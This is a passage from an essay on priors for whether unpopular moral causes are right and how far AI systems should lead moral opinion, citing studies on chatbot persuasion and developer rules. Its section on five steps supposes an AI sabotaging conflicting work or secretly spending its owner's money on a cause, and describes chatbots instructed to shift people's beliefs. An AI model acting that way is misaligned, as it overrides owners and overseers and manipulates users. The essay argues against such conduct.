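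The history of compulsory sterilization is evidence against anyone who claims that accuracy. In 1927 the US Supreme Court upheld a state sterilization law in *Buck v. Bell* by eight votes to one. The majority included Oliver Wendell Holmes and Louis Brandeis, two of the most admired judges in the court's history. Pierce Butler dissented without giving reasons, so nobody can tell whether he had a better argument or was right by luck. A law student who had researched this history, commenting on the blogger Scott Alexander's essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, thought that virtually everyone involved had very convincing arguments. This is only one reader's impression, but it is consistent with the lopsided vote.

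Alexander's essay describes the same problem with theories about ancient history. He read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote the chronology of the ancient world, and found him obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals and found them obviously correct, and so on. He gave up when he noticed that other fringe authors were almost as convincing and that their theories contradicted one another. He concluded that if false arguments sound as good to him as true ones, an argument's persuasiveness is no evidence that it is true, and he should keep his prior.

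Experiments have measured something close to this ratio for factual claims. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discuss it with a chatbot that had been told to argue either for or against it. A fact-check rated about nine in ten of the theories false. In the first experiment, with 1,092 participants, arguments for the theories raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100 and arguments against lowered it by 12.1, a difference that could easily be chance. Participants rated the arguments for the theories as slightly stronger, at 4.11 out of 5 against 3.84, so anyone relying on that impression would have leaned the wrong way.

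Very large changes of mind were more informative. Belief moved by 40 points or more for 16% of the people who heard arguments against a theory and 7% of those who heard arguments for it. A shift that large was therefore about 2.3 times as likely when the chatbot argued for the side that was usually right. That ratio would raise a prior of 7% to 14% and a prior of 33% to 53%.

In another experiment, Costello and colleagues told the chatbot to use only accurate claims. Arguments for the theories then raised belief by only 4.6 points, while arguments against still lowered it by 11. So an argument's persuasiveness is better evidence of its truth when its facts have been checked. Fact-checking would have helped against the eugenicists' claims about heredity, but it can't test the moral premise that the state may decide who has children.

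People also change their moral judgments after hearing one side. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) describes a chatbot that discussed immoral acts with people who had rated the acts on a scale from 1 to 9. It was instructed to push ratings below 5 up and ratings above 5 down, so the direction of its argument depended on the person's initial rating, regardless of the merits of the case.

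Persuaders may unintentionally reveal that they don't believe what they are saying. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), persuaders had the least success when arguing for claims they knew to be false. This offers little protection against bad moral causes, because most of their advocates are sincere.

Arguments are still useful. Alexander trusts his own reasoning on most subjects, and he notes that people who never learn to distrust arguments are more likely to become terrorists or cranks, but that only they can discover that something basic is wrong. A reasonable default ratio for a good moral argument from a sincere advocate might be 2 or 3, and higher if the argument has survived years of replies from able opponents.

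### Cases and arguments that are not independent

Laplace's rule treats the 28 movements as separate trials. They weren't. The sample included both the Slow movement and Slow Food, which is part of it, and the anti-capitalist and Occupy movements shared supporters and opponents. If the movements form groups whose members tend to succeed or fail together, the sample is worth fewer independent cases:

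effective cases = cases / (1 + (group size − 1) × correlation)

If the 28 movements form seven groups of four, with a correlation of one-third within each group, they provide as much information as 28 / (1 + 3 × 1/3) = 14 independent cases. The ranges in brackets have a 95% chance of containing the true rate, given the even prior over rates.

| What counts as success | 28 independent cases | Worth 14 independent cases |
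|---|---|---|
| Total victory | 7% (1% to 18%) | 9% (1% to 27%) |
| Total victory or major success | 33% (18% to 51%) | 34% (14% to 58%) |

The ranges widen, and both estimates move toward 50% because a smaller sample does less to shift the even prior.

Errors that all the cases share are worse, because more data doesn't remove them. The philosopher Nick Beckstead (2013) compares two compasses in his doctoral dissertation. The first wobbles at random around north, so anyone who watches it for long enough can find north. The second wobbles around a single reading taken from the first. It is better than nothing, but watching it longer only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong direction. A coder who judges every movement by present values has the same problem as someone using the second compass, and the bracketed ranges don't account for this shared error.

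Arguments can share errors too. Three arguments with a likelihood ratio of 2 each would raise a 7% probability to 36% if they were independent, but only to 13% if they all restated one principle. Beckstead similarly argues that many variations on one counterexample to a moral theory count for little more than the original, because whatever misleads us about one probably misleads us about the rest.

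### Objections to starting from history

The first objection is that the class is arbitrary. The 28 movements include the organic food movement and a campaign for voluntary human extinction, and it is hard to say why either should affect anyone's view of prison abolition, for example. This is the reference class problem again. One can report the range of rates across several classes or, as Beck suggests, combine the rates.

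A moral claim should be judged on its merits. Slavery was wrong because of what it did to people, regardless of how often other reformers turned out to be right. But we sometimes misjudge the merits, so we still have to decide how confident to be after examining them. Beckstead considers a related objection, that statistical reasoning suits science but not moral philosophy, which proceeds by thought alone. He replies with an example from mathematics. Suppose we can't prove that every differentiable function is continuous, but we have a fallible test for each property, and the functions we try keep passing both. Our confidence in the general claim should depend on how plausible it was beforehand, how often the tests fail, and whether they fail on the same functions. It is hard to see why the same reasoning wouldn't apply to ethics.

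People who judge a view only on its merits usually have a prior without noticing it. Someone who becomes 91% confident after hearing an argument that multiplies the odds by ten must have started from even odds. They can't start there for every cause, because the probabilities of ten incompatible views would then add up to 500%.

The objection that new questions are unlike old ones is stronger. Beck's main test for departing from a base rate is whether the underlying conditions have changed dramatically. Beckstead considers the objection that past moral errors were mostly selfish prejudices, which reveal little about abstract questions such as how much future generations matter. He answers that neglect of future people fits the old pattern well, since the living are a small, powerful group who benefit at the expense of a much larger group that can't defend itself. This is a good reason to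 doubt the majority view, but a weaker reason to believe any particular alternative.

Someone who thinks history is a poor guide to new questions can count each old case as a quarter of a case. The 28 movements then count as 7, and the estimates become 14% and 36%. Ignoring history gives 50%, which is far too high as the average probability across several rival views.

### The rate people use anyway

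The best argument for using a historical rate is that people who refuse to name a probability still act on one, and writing the number down lets others dispute it. Beckstead's *Common sense as a prior* makes the first point about a different question. He had met people who said they were suspending judgment about whether anyone can improve the distant future, yet made decisions as though the effect were almost exactly zero, which he calls a strong, precise claim. Similarly, a donor who says nobody can know whether a despised cause is right, and gives it nothing, is treating the chance as too small to matter, while an activist who gives it everything is assuming a large one.

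People also neglect rates when they have a vivid description. Beck recounts an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky told some participants that a set of personality sketches came from a group of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told others that the group had 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Both sets of participants judged each person's profession mostly by the sketch and largely ignored the proportions. People probably also judge a cause that sounds like abolition by the resemblance, and largely ignore how often such causes were vindicated.

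A low prior doesn't justify ignoring a cause. Williams gives the example of a driver who isn't sure of having enough gas and stops to refill, because stopping is much less trouble than running out. He thinks someone unsure whether animals matter morally could reasonably become a vegan on the same grounds. A prior of seven percent may be enough to justify a small precaution against an enormous wrong.

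### Common sense as a rival prior

Philosophers have mostly drawn priors from sources other than history. Bayes' rule doesn't determine the first prior, and a post on Econlib (2005) credits the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid with the view that it should come from common sense. A moral minority's view departs from common sense almost by definition, so Reid's approach implies a low prior without specifying a number.

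In *Common sense as a prior*, Beckstead gives a more specific version. He recommends starting from what a broad group of people would believe if they were trying to be accurate, and choosing those people by signs of trustworthiness that most others would accept, such as academic or business success. A dissenter may depart from the group's view only on grounds its members would accept if they had the same evidence. Trying to convince them is a good test of this, but winning a debate is much weaker evidence. Beckstead thinks an ordinary high school student who believes in evolution should hardly change their mind after badly losing a debate to the world's smartest creationist.

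When people cite great nonconformists, he replies that the gamblers who won the most may have used the riskiest strategies, but so did the gamblers who lost the most. When people object that common sense is often wrong, he answers that the question is whether it is wrong more often than the person who rejects it. He can therefore believe both that moral error has been widespread and that most people should defer more than they do.

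Beckstead's method works worst in the cases where moral minorities most need it. In 1790, many of the successful and educated men of South Carolina were slaveholders who did not want to be persuaded to give up slavery. In the 1920s, scientists and judges would have given a high prior to the view that compulsory sterilization was justified. Beckstead admits that the method is less helpful in politics and religion, where people seldom consider arguments with the aim of being accurate, and many moral disputes are political or religious. A vindication rate has a different weakness, since it gives the same prior to every cause in the class, however implausible.

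Explaining the majority's mistake may help to separate correct dissenters from mistaken ones. In *Moral Knowledge and the Genealogy of Error*, the philosopher Nicholas Smyth argues that people who claim moral knowledge that many others have lacked must explain why the others went wrong and they did not. His example is Suzy, who sees a stick in an aquarium and thinks it is bent. If 1,000 people agree with her and one doesn't, she can cite normal human eyesight. If 10,000 people with normal eyesight disagree, she can't, and she must find a difference between her situation and theirs that makes her view more reliable.

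Abolitionists could explain why slaveholders might be wrong about slavery, since slaveholders profited from it and abolitionists did not. Many causes have no comparable explanation. Even a good explanation is limited evidence, because a eugenicist could have said that sentiment and religion blinded the opponents of sterilization.

### Between 2% and 33%

Based on this one sample, a reasonable prior that a minority cause is right could be anywhere from about 2% to about 33%.

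The low end counts a cause as right only if it won a total victory, which gives 7%, or odds of 1 to 14. It also assumes that successful movements are three times as likely as failed ones to appear on Wikipedia's list, and dividing the odds by three gives 1 to 42, or 2%. Someone who thinks that many of the causes that lost or are still unfinished were right should use a higher figure.

The high end of the range assumes that every movement that had a major success was right, including both abortion movements, and that the list is a fair sample of causes. Both assumptions are generous, so the upper part of the range is harder to defend than the lower part. The 60% figure, which counts partial successes, is even harder to defend, because winning a small concession is little evidence that a movement was right.

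After an argument with a likelihood ratio of 3, the low end becomes 7% and the high end 60%.

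## How far an AI should lead moral opinion

A developer who gives an unpopular moral cause a 2% to 33% chance of being right still has to decide what an AI system should do about it. If a small movement is wrong, an AI does little harm by telling a curious user what the movement believes, but it could do a lot of harm by secretly spending its owner's money on the movement.

### Five steps from examining to acting

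An AI can work through the reasons for an unpopular view, present it fairly alongside competing views, argue for it when a user asks, or promote it unasked in conversations about something else. It can also act on the view, for example by sabotaging work that conflicts with it. Each step usually exposes more people to a possible mistake than the one before and gives them less chance to object, so each needs a higher probability that the view is right.

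Suppose that acting on a wrong view costs four times what acting on a right one gains. If 80 of 100 such views are right, the 80 gains exactly balance the 20 costs of four each. Acting therefore pays on average only if the view is more than 80% likely to be right. In general:

threshold = cost if the view is wrong / (cost if it is wrong + gain if it is right)

The table applies this to all five steps, using invented costs. The last two columns show how strong an argument must be, as a likelihood ratio, to raise a view from each end of the prior range to the threshold.

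| Step | Cost if wrong, compared with gain if right | Threshold | Ratio needed from 2% | Ratio needed from 33% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examine it | 1/100 | 1% | none | none |
| Present it fairly | 1/20 | 5% | 2 | none |
| Argue for it when asked | 1/4 | 20% | 11 | none |
| Promote it unasked | 1 | 50% | 42 | 2 |
| Act on it | 4 | 80% | 168 | 8 |

A good moral argument might have a likelihood ratio of 2 or 3. If a view starts with a 2% probability, such an argument justifies presenting the view but not arguing for it. If the view starts at 33%, the argument justifies promoting it but not acting on it. To reach a ratio of 8, a judge would have to be right about moral arguments 89% of the time, and to reach 168, more than 99% of the time.

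An AI that acted only on arguments it found convincing could still do more harm than good. If 7 of 100 unpopular views are right and the AI judges arguments correctly 80% of the time, it would act on about 6 right views and 19 wrong ones. If acting on a wrong view does four times as much harm as acting on a right one does good, the AI would do about 6 units of good and 74 of harm. It would need to judge arguments correctly about 98% of the time for the good to equal the harm.

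An activist could object to counting a false alarm as four times as bad as a correct call is good, because ending an atrocity does far more good than a false alarm does harm. If the good were ten times the harm, the threshold would fall to 9%, and many unpopular causes would pass. But the estimate of what is at stake usually comes from the same reasoning as the view itself, as when eugenicists thought the future of the human race depended on their cause. Ten incompatible views, each with a 10% chance of being right and supposedly enormous stakes, would all pass the 9% test.

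The calculation also compares acting with doing nothing, but an AI could instead put the case to people who are able to act. If explaining the case secured three-quarters of the gain with no downside, acting alone would add only the last quarter, and the threshold would rise from 80% to 94%.

A dissenting moral view can be worth discussing even if it is wrong. If the benefit Mill saw in arguing against mistaken opinions outweighs the harm, an AI can justifiably present such views fairly, however unlikely they are to be right. A low vindication rate is therefore a strong reason for an AI not to act on dissenting views, but hardly any reason not to discuss them.

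The order of the steps can also change. Promoting a mistaken view to millions of people could do much more damage than a small action the user can easily reverse, such as choosing free-range eggs when the user left the choice open.

### An AI that follows

The simplest policy is for an AI to adopt the moral views most people hold. Its defenders mostly start from the idea that people should stay in charge. Suleyman (2026), who heads Microsoft's AI division, writes in *A warning about ‘model welfare’* that AI systems are "designed to follow instructions, and accomplish goals set by humans" and must remain so. He thinks it may be impossible to control a system that believes it has rights. Humanists UK's *Humanists pass global declaration on artificial intelligence and human values* (2025) reports that Humanists International, a federation of humanist groups, adopted a declaration of ten principles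 for AI in July 2025. According to International Policy Digest, one of them is that AI should assist human ethics and not replace it. The magazine adds that algorithms bear no moral responsibility.

The historical rate gives some support to a policy of always siding with the majority. If most dissenting views are wrong, an AI that follows this policy will be right more often than one that picks dissenting views at random. But it will also make every mistake the majority makes, so its error rate is at least the overturn rate, if later generations were right to give those views up. In Georgia in 1790, it would have told people that slavery was acceptable, and the petitioners' arguments could not have changed its answer, because it would have considered only how many people agreed with them.

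A developer would also have to choose whose opinion to follow. In South Carolina in 1860, public opinion on slavery depended on whether enslaved people were counted. Today, an AI that followed local opinion on caste would tell many Indian users that women should not marry outside their caste. Someone would also have to find out what people think. A conference volume from AISB (2025), a British society for AI research, opens with the claim that "There is no neutral AI", because collecting data already involves choosing what to measure. Talkie, the model trained on old text, matched early Gallup polls little better than chance, so a developer can't assume that a model's own answers match the public's.

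Suleyman is writing about control, and an AI can be controllable without agreeing with people. It could accept every instruction to stop and still tell a user who asked that a common practice seemed wrong to it. A perfectly obedient AI could also lead opinion if its owner told it to campaign for a cause. His argument is therefore a good reason to set a very high threshold for acting against people's wishes, but it has little bearing on whether an AI should argue for an unpopular view when asked to.

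### An AI that lags

Hardly anyone argues openly that an AI should lag behind current moral opinion, but Hanson's claim that modern values are drifting would be a reason for it to do so. If recent changes in opinion are mostly drift, an AI that kept to older views would preserve something worth keeping. AI models already lag a little, since their training text is always older than their conversations.

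An AI that accepted a reform only after it had been in force for 25 years would have rejected national Prohibition but accepted compulsory sterilization, just as the same rule does when used to count adoptions. It also would not have accepted votes for American women until 1945.

Whether an AI should wait before accepting new reforms depends on how many of them are mistakes. Suppose 70 of 100 new reforms are right. Of the 30 mistakes, legislators repeal 20 after an average of 12 years, and the other 10 last. Over the first 25 years, an AI that accepted every reform at once would support mistakes for 490 reform-years (20 × 12 + 10 × 25). An AI that waited 25 years would support none of the mistakes but would oppose good reforms for 1,750 reform-years (70 × 25). In this example, waiting is better only if a year of supporting a bad reform is more than about 3.6 times as harmful as a year of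 opposing a good one.

If only 30 of the 100 reforms were right, waiting would probably be better. The answer depends on the share of *adopted* reforms that were right, which a vindication rate doesn't measure. A society could adopt only good causes even if 95% of its minority causes were wrong.

### An AI that leads

In the January 2026 text of *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values Anthropic wants its AI model Claude to have, the company hopes that if Claude comes to see moral questions more clearly than people do, it will use legitimate argument to help them see further too. This is a limited form of leadership, because the people who hear the argument still make the decision.

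Huemer's account credits moral progress to people who are a little less biased than their neighbors, which could support a larger role for AI in leading moral opinion. An AI doesn't own slaves or have a daughter whose marriage prospects might bias its judgment, and it can read the complaints of people whom the majority ignores. In 1790 it could have weighed the testimony of people who had escaped from slavery as carefully as James Jackson's speeches defending slavery.

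But an AI has other sources of bias. Its developer has commercial interests, and its training text comes disproportionately from people who could write and publish. It may also reason about morality in ways that people wouldn't accept on reflection. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Claude's new constitution* was optimistic about what people would conclude if they became far more intelligent and had a very long time to think, but not about what Claude would conclude. The commenter called Claude "a bizarre alien mind" whose preferences its makers can inspect and steer only to a very limited extent.

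If the commenter is right, the historical rate may not apply to an AI's dissent at all. The minorities in the record were human, and many had suffered from the practices they opposed. Views that an AI arrived at by itself would belong to a reference class with no cases in it, and their vindication rate could be higher than the human one or much lower.

Historians could build a rough record with models trained only on old text. For example, they could ask a model with a cut-off of 1900 which majority views of its day were mistaken, and check its answers against later opinion. If 10 of its 50 proposals were later endorsed, compared with only 5% of all minority demands from the period, its success rate would be four times that of random choice, but 80% of its proposals would be wrong by that standard. The historians would still be judging by present values, and would have to make sure that no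 later text had leaked into the training data.

Without such a record, a developer has little basis for being confident enough in an AI's own moral discoveries to meet a high threshold. The AI can still offer them as arguments, and people can examine them as they would anyone else's.

### The same mistake in every conversation

Human reformers mostly make their mistakes separately. Suppose 1,000 advisers each independently have a 20% chance of being wrong about a moral question. About 200 will be wrong, and anyone who consults several will notice that they disagree. If everyone instead consults the same AI, which is also wrong 20% of the time, the average error rate is the same, but one time in five everyone gets the wrong answer without hearing a second opinion.

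Shared errors matter more if people adopt what they hear. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots on OpenAI's GPT-4o. One reasoned from moral rules, such as never using a person merely as a means, and the other from consequences. The researchers then measured how much talking with each chatbot changed people's moral leanings.

They used 20 dilemmas about harmful acts. In ten, the harm brought about a greater good, so rules and consequences pointed in opposite directions. In the other ten, the harm did less good and both approaches rejected it. Comparing a person's answers gives two scores:

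outcome score = share rejected when the harm does little good − share rejected when it does more good

rule score = share rejected when the harm does more good / (1 − outcome score)

Someone who rejects nine of ten harms that do little good, and five of ten that do more good, has an outcome score of 0.4 and a rule score of 0.5/0.6, or 0.83. The rule score is undefined for anyone with an outcome score of 1, so the researchers had to drop a few participants.

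In the first experiment, 124 people judged the dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each one with one of the chatbots and then judged it again, and two weeks after that they judged them alone once more. People who talked to the rule-based chatbot moved toward rules, and people who talked to the other moved toward consequences. Right after the conversations, the average person in the rule-based group had a higher rule score than about 82% of the other group, if the scores follow a bell curve. Two weeks later the figure was about 70%. The corresponding figures for the outcome scores were about 84% and 77%.

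The gap between the groups' rule scores shrank by about two-fifths in two weeks, though Lyu and colleagues describe the fading as slight. They think participants had internalized the principles, but the later test used the same dilemmas people had already discussed, so some may just have remembered what they had decided. Also, 34 of the 160 recruits did not complete all three rounds.

The second experiment is more relevant to moral change. Lyu and colleagues assigned 274 Americans to one of the two chatbots or to a control group that judged the dilemmas alone. All of them then rated eleven new policies their local government might introduce, including abortion rights, legal euthanasia, gun restrictions, compulsory military service and harsher interrogation of terrorists. The chatbots had not argued about these policies. The rule-based chatbot shifted people toward rules, and the researchers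 estimated that this shift made them less likely to vote for each of the eleven policies and less likely to agree with ten of them. The outcome-based chatbot had no consistent effect on views of the policies.

The eleven policies don't belong to one political party, so the result looks like a general reluctance to change. The researchers had predicted this, because people who care most about not breaking moral rules often feel safer leaving a policy as it is. But every policy was new, and many involved harm or compulsion. Without questions about repealing existing laws, the experiment can't distinguish a dislike of change from a dislike of these policies. The estimates also depend on the assumption that the shift in moral leanings caused the answers, and nobody measured whether the effect on policy views lasted beyond the session.

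Lyu and colleagues told their chatbots to reason in one way about every dilemma, so ordinary chatbots may have weaker effects. Costello and colleagues also used a chatbot instructed to push people in a given direction, and *Brief chatbot interactions* used chatbots with the same kind of instructions. These experiments show that AI can change moral opinions, but not how much AI products are already changing them.

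### How a society's opinion could stop changing

Value lock-in is the lasting entrenchment of one set of moral views. An AI could cause it unintentionally by pulling people back toward the prevailing view as fast as dissenters persuaded them to leave it.

Suppose 10% of a population supports a cause, and each year its advocates persuade 3% of everyone else. The cause reaches a majority in 20 years. Now suppose that each year some supporters also abandon the cause because of conversations with AI.

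| Supporters won back each year | When the cause passes 50% | Where support levels off |
|---|---|---|
| None | after 20 years | 100% |
| 1% | after 24 years | 75% |
| 2% | after 32 years | 60% |
| 3% | never | 50% |
| 6% | never | 33% |

If AI slows a moral minority's cause, a small effect only delays it, but an effect above a certain size stops it permanently. Nobody has measured the size of this effect for real chatbots, and advocates can use AI too, so AI could speed up change as easily as slow it. Models also learn from text that people write after talking to models, so an early error could reappear in training data and make it seem that most people agree with it.

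An AI that held moral opinion steady would block bad causes as well as good ones. In 1905, it might have spared a country compulsory sterilization. If most minority causes are wrong, it might prevent more bad changes than good ones. But a society that has already made a mistake needs dissenters to correct it. Such an AI would have worked against the people who wanted to repeal Prohibition and those who opposed sterilization after the courts approved it, because both were trying to change settled policy. A low vindication rate is a reason to demand evidence for new causes, but not to stop people from correcting existing mistakes.

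An AI that leads moral opinion could also cause lock-in if it persuaded nearly everyone of one new view and then defended that view against critics. The danger comes from giving everyone the same answer, whether old or new. Presenting several views fairly does much less to entrench any one of them, since people who hear the same arguments can still reach different conclusions.

### What developers ask of their models

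Developers have published rules that bear on most of the five steps. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behavior. In the same article, OpenAI says it wants AI that more people can "access, understand, and help shape", rather than AI that a few people control.

The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, from 2024, included the default "Don't try to change anyone's mind", as listed in thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. Read strictly, that would have ruled out arguing against slavery with a slaveholder. The 2025 version, as listed in thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, tells the model to "Assume an objective point of view" and to "Present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum". Users can override both of these rules, so they can ask for a one-sided case for an unpopular cause.

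That version of OpenAI's Model Spec barred the model from promoting a view unasked. According to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*, the model was not allowed to steer users by emphasizing some perspectives and leaving out others, and developers were not allowed to present a model with a hidden agenda as neutral. On taxation, for example, the model was supposed to give the arguments on both sides.

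An AI that presents both sides of a moral dispute can still be ahead of or behind prevailing opinion, depending on the time and place. In Georgia in 1790, a fair account of the case against slavery would have been radical. Someone also has to decide which questions still have two sides, because an AI that gave equal space to arguments for and against slavery today would be behind nearly everyone.

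Anthropic's constitution, which the company calls "the final authority on our vision for Claude", relies more on judgment and less on rules. In its summary, the company says it wants Claude to show good judgment in situations of "moral uncertainty and disagreement". In *Hurtling Forward, Anthropic Views Ethics as an 'Ongoing Inquiry'*, rickmossart highlights the statement that "our collective moral knowledge is still evolving". Anthropic also expects that parts of its current thinking may look "deeply wrong in retrospect", in a passage that thezvi reprints in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*.

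In the January 2026 text, Anthropic accepts that Claude may reach new and controversial conclusions when it inquires into ethics, but wants it to keep a very strong default toward behaving conventionally. If Claude's reasoning leads to a conclusion that seriously conflicts with values most people share, the company wants it to treat the conflict as a sign that the reasoning has gone wrong, however convincing it seems.

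Anthropic's rule that an AI should respect values most people share works much like a low prior that moral dissenters are right, although Anthropic gives no number. Its weakness is that widely shared values have sometimes been terrible. Anthropic's examples are norms such as those against murder and torture, which few moral minorities have asked people to give up. Abolition conflicted with the prevailing view of property but not of murder, so an AI following the rule in 1790 could have supported abolition if it gave more weight to norms like the one against murder.

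The constitution also ranks human oversight above Claude's own ethics for now. According to The Decoder, this is because a model may have flawed beliefs or values, or may not understand its situation well enough, and people need to be able to correct it. This argument is about the reliability of current training, so it would apply even if every moral minority in history had been right, because an AI can wrongly believe it belongs to such a minority.

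Microsoft also puts control first in its draft code of conduct, whose single overriding objective is that humans must retain meaningful control over AI (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*). The draft bars models from evading human oversight, helping with biological or nuclear weapons and carrying out offensive cyber operations. Microsoft is not yet training models on it and plans a revised version by the end of 2026, for use from 2027. The company justifies the code by pointing to recent hacking campaigns by AI agents and warns that "there's no time to waste". A ban on evading oversight limits what a model may do about an unpopular moral view, however likely the view is to be right, but it doesn't settle what the model should say when a user asks whether the view is correct.

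Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI bases its rules on how often moral minorities turned out to be right, and Microsoft's stated reasons don't depend on it either. A better estimate would probably change little in the rules on acting, because even the top of the prior range is far below 80%, but it could matter for the rules on arguing and promoting. A developer who put the rate at 33% would have reason to let a model defend an unpopular view whenever a user asked for its opinion, while one who put it at 2% might prefer that the model describe the view and give the main objections.
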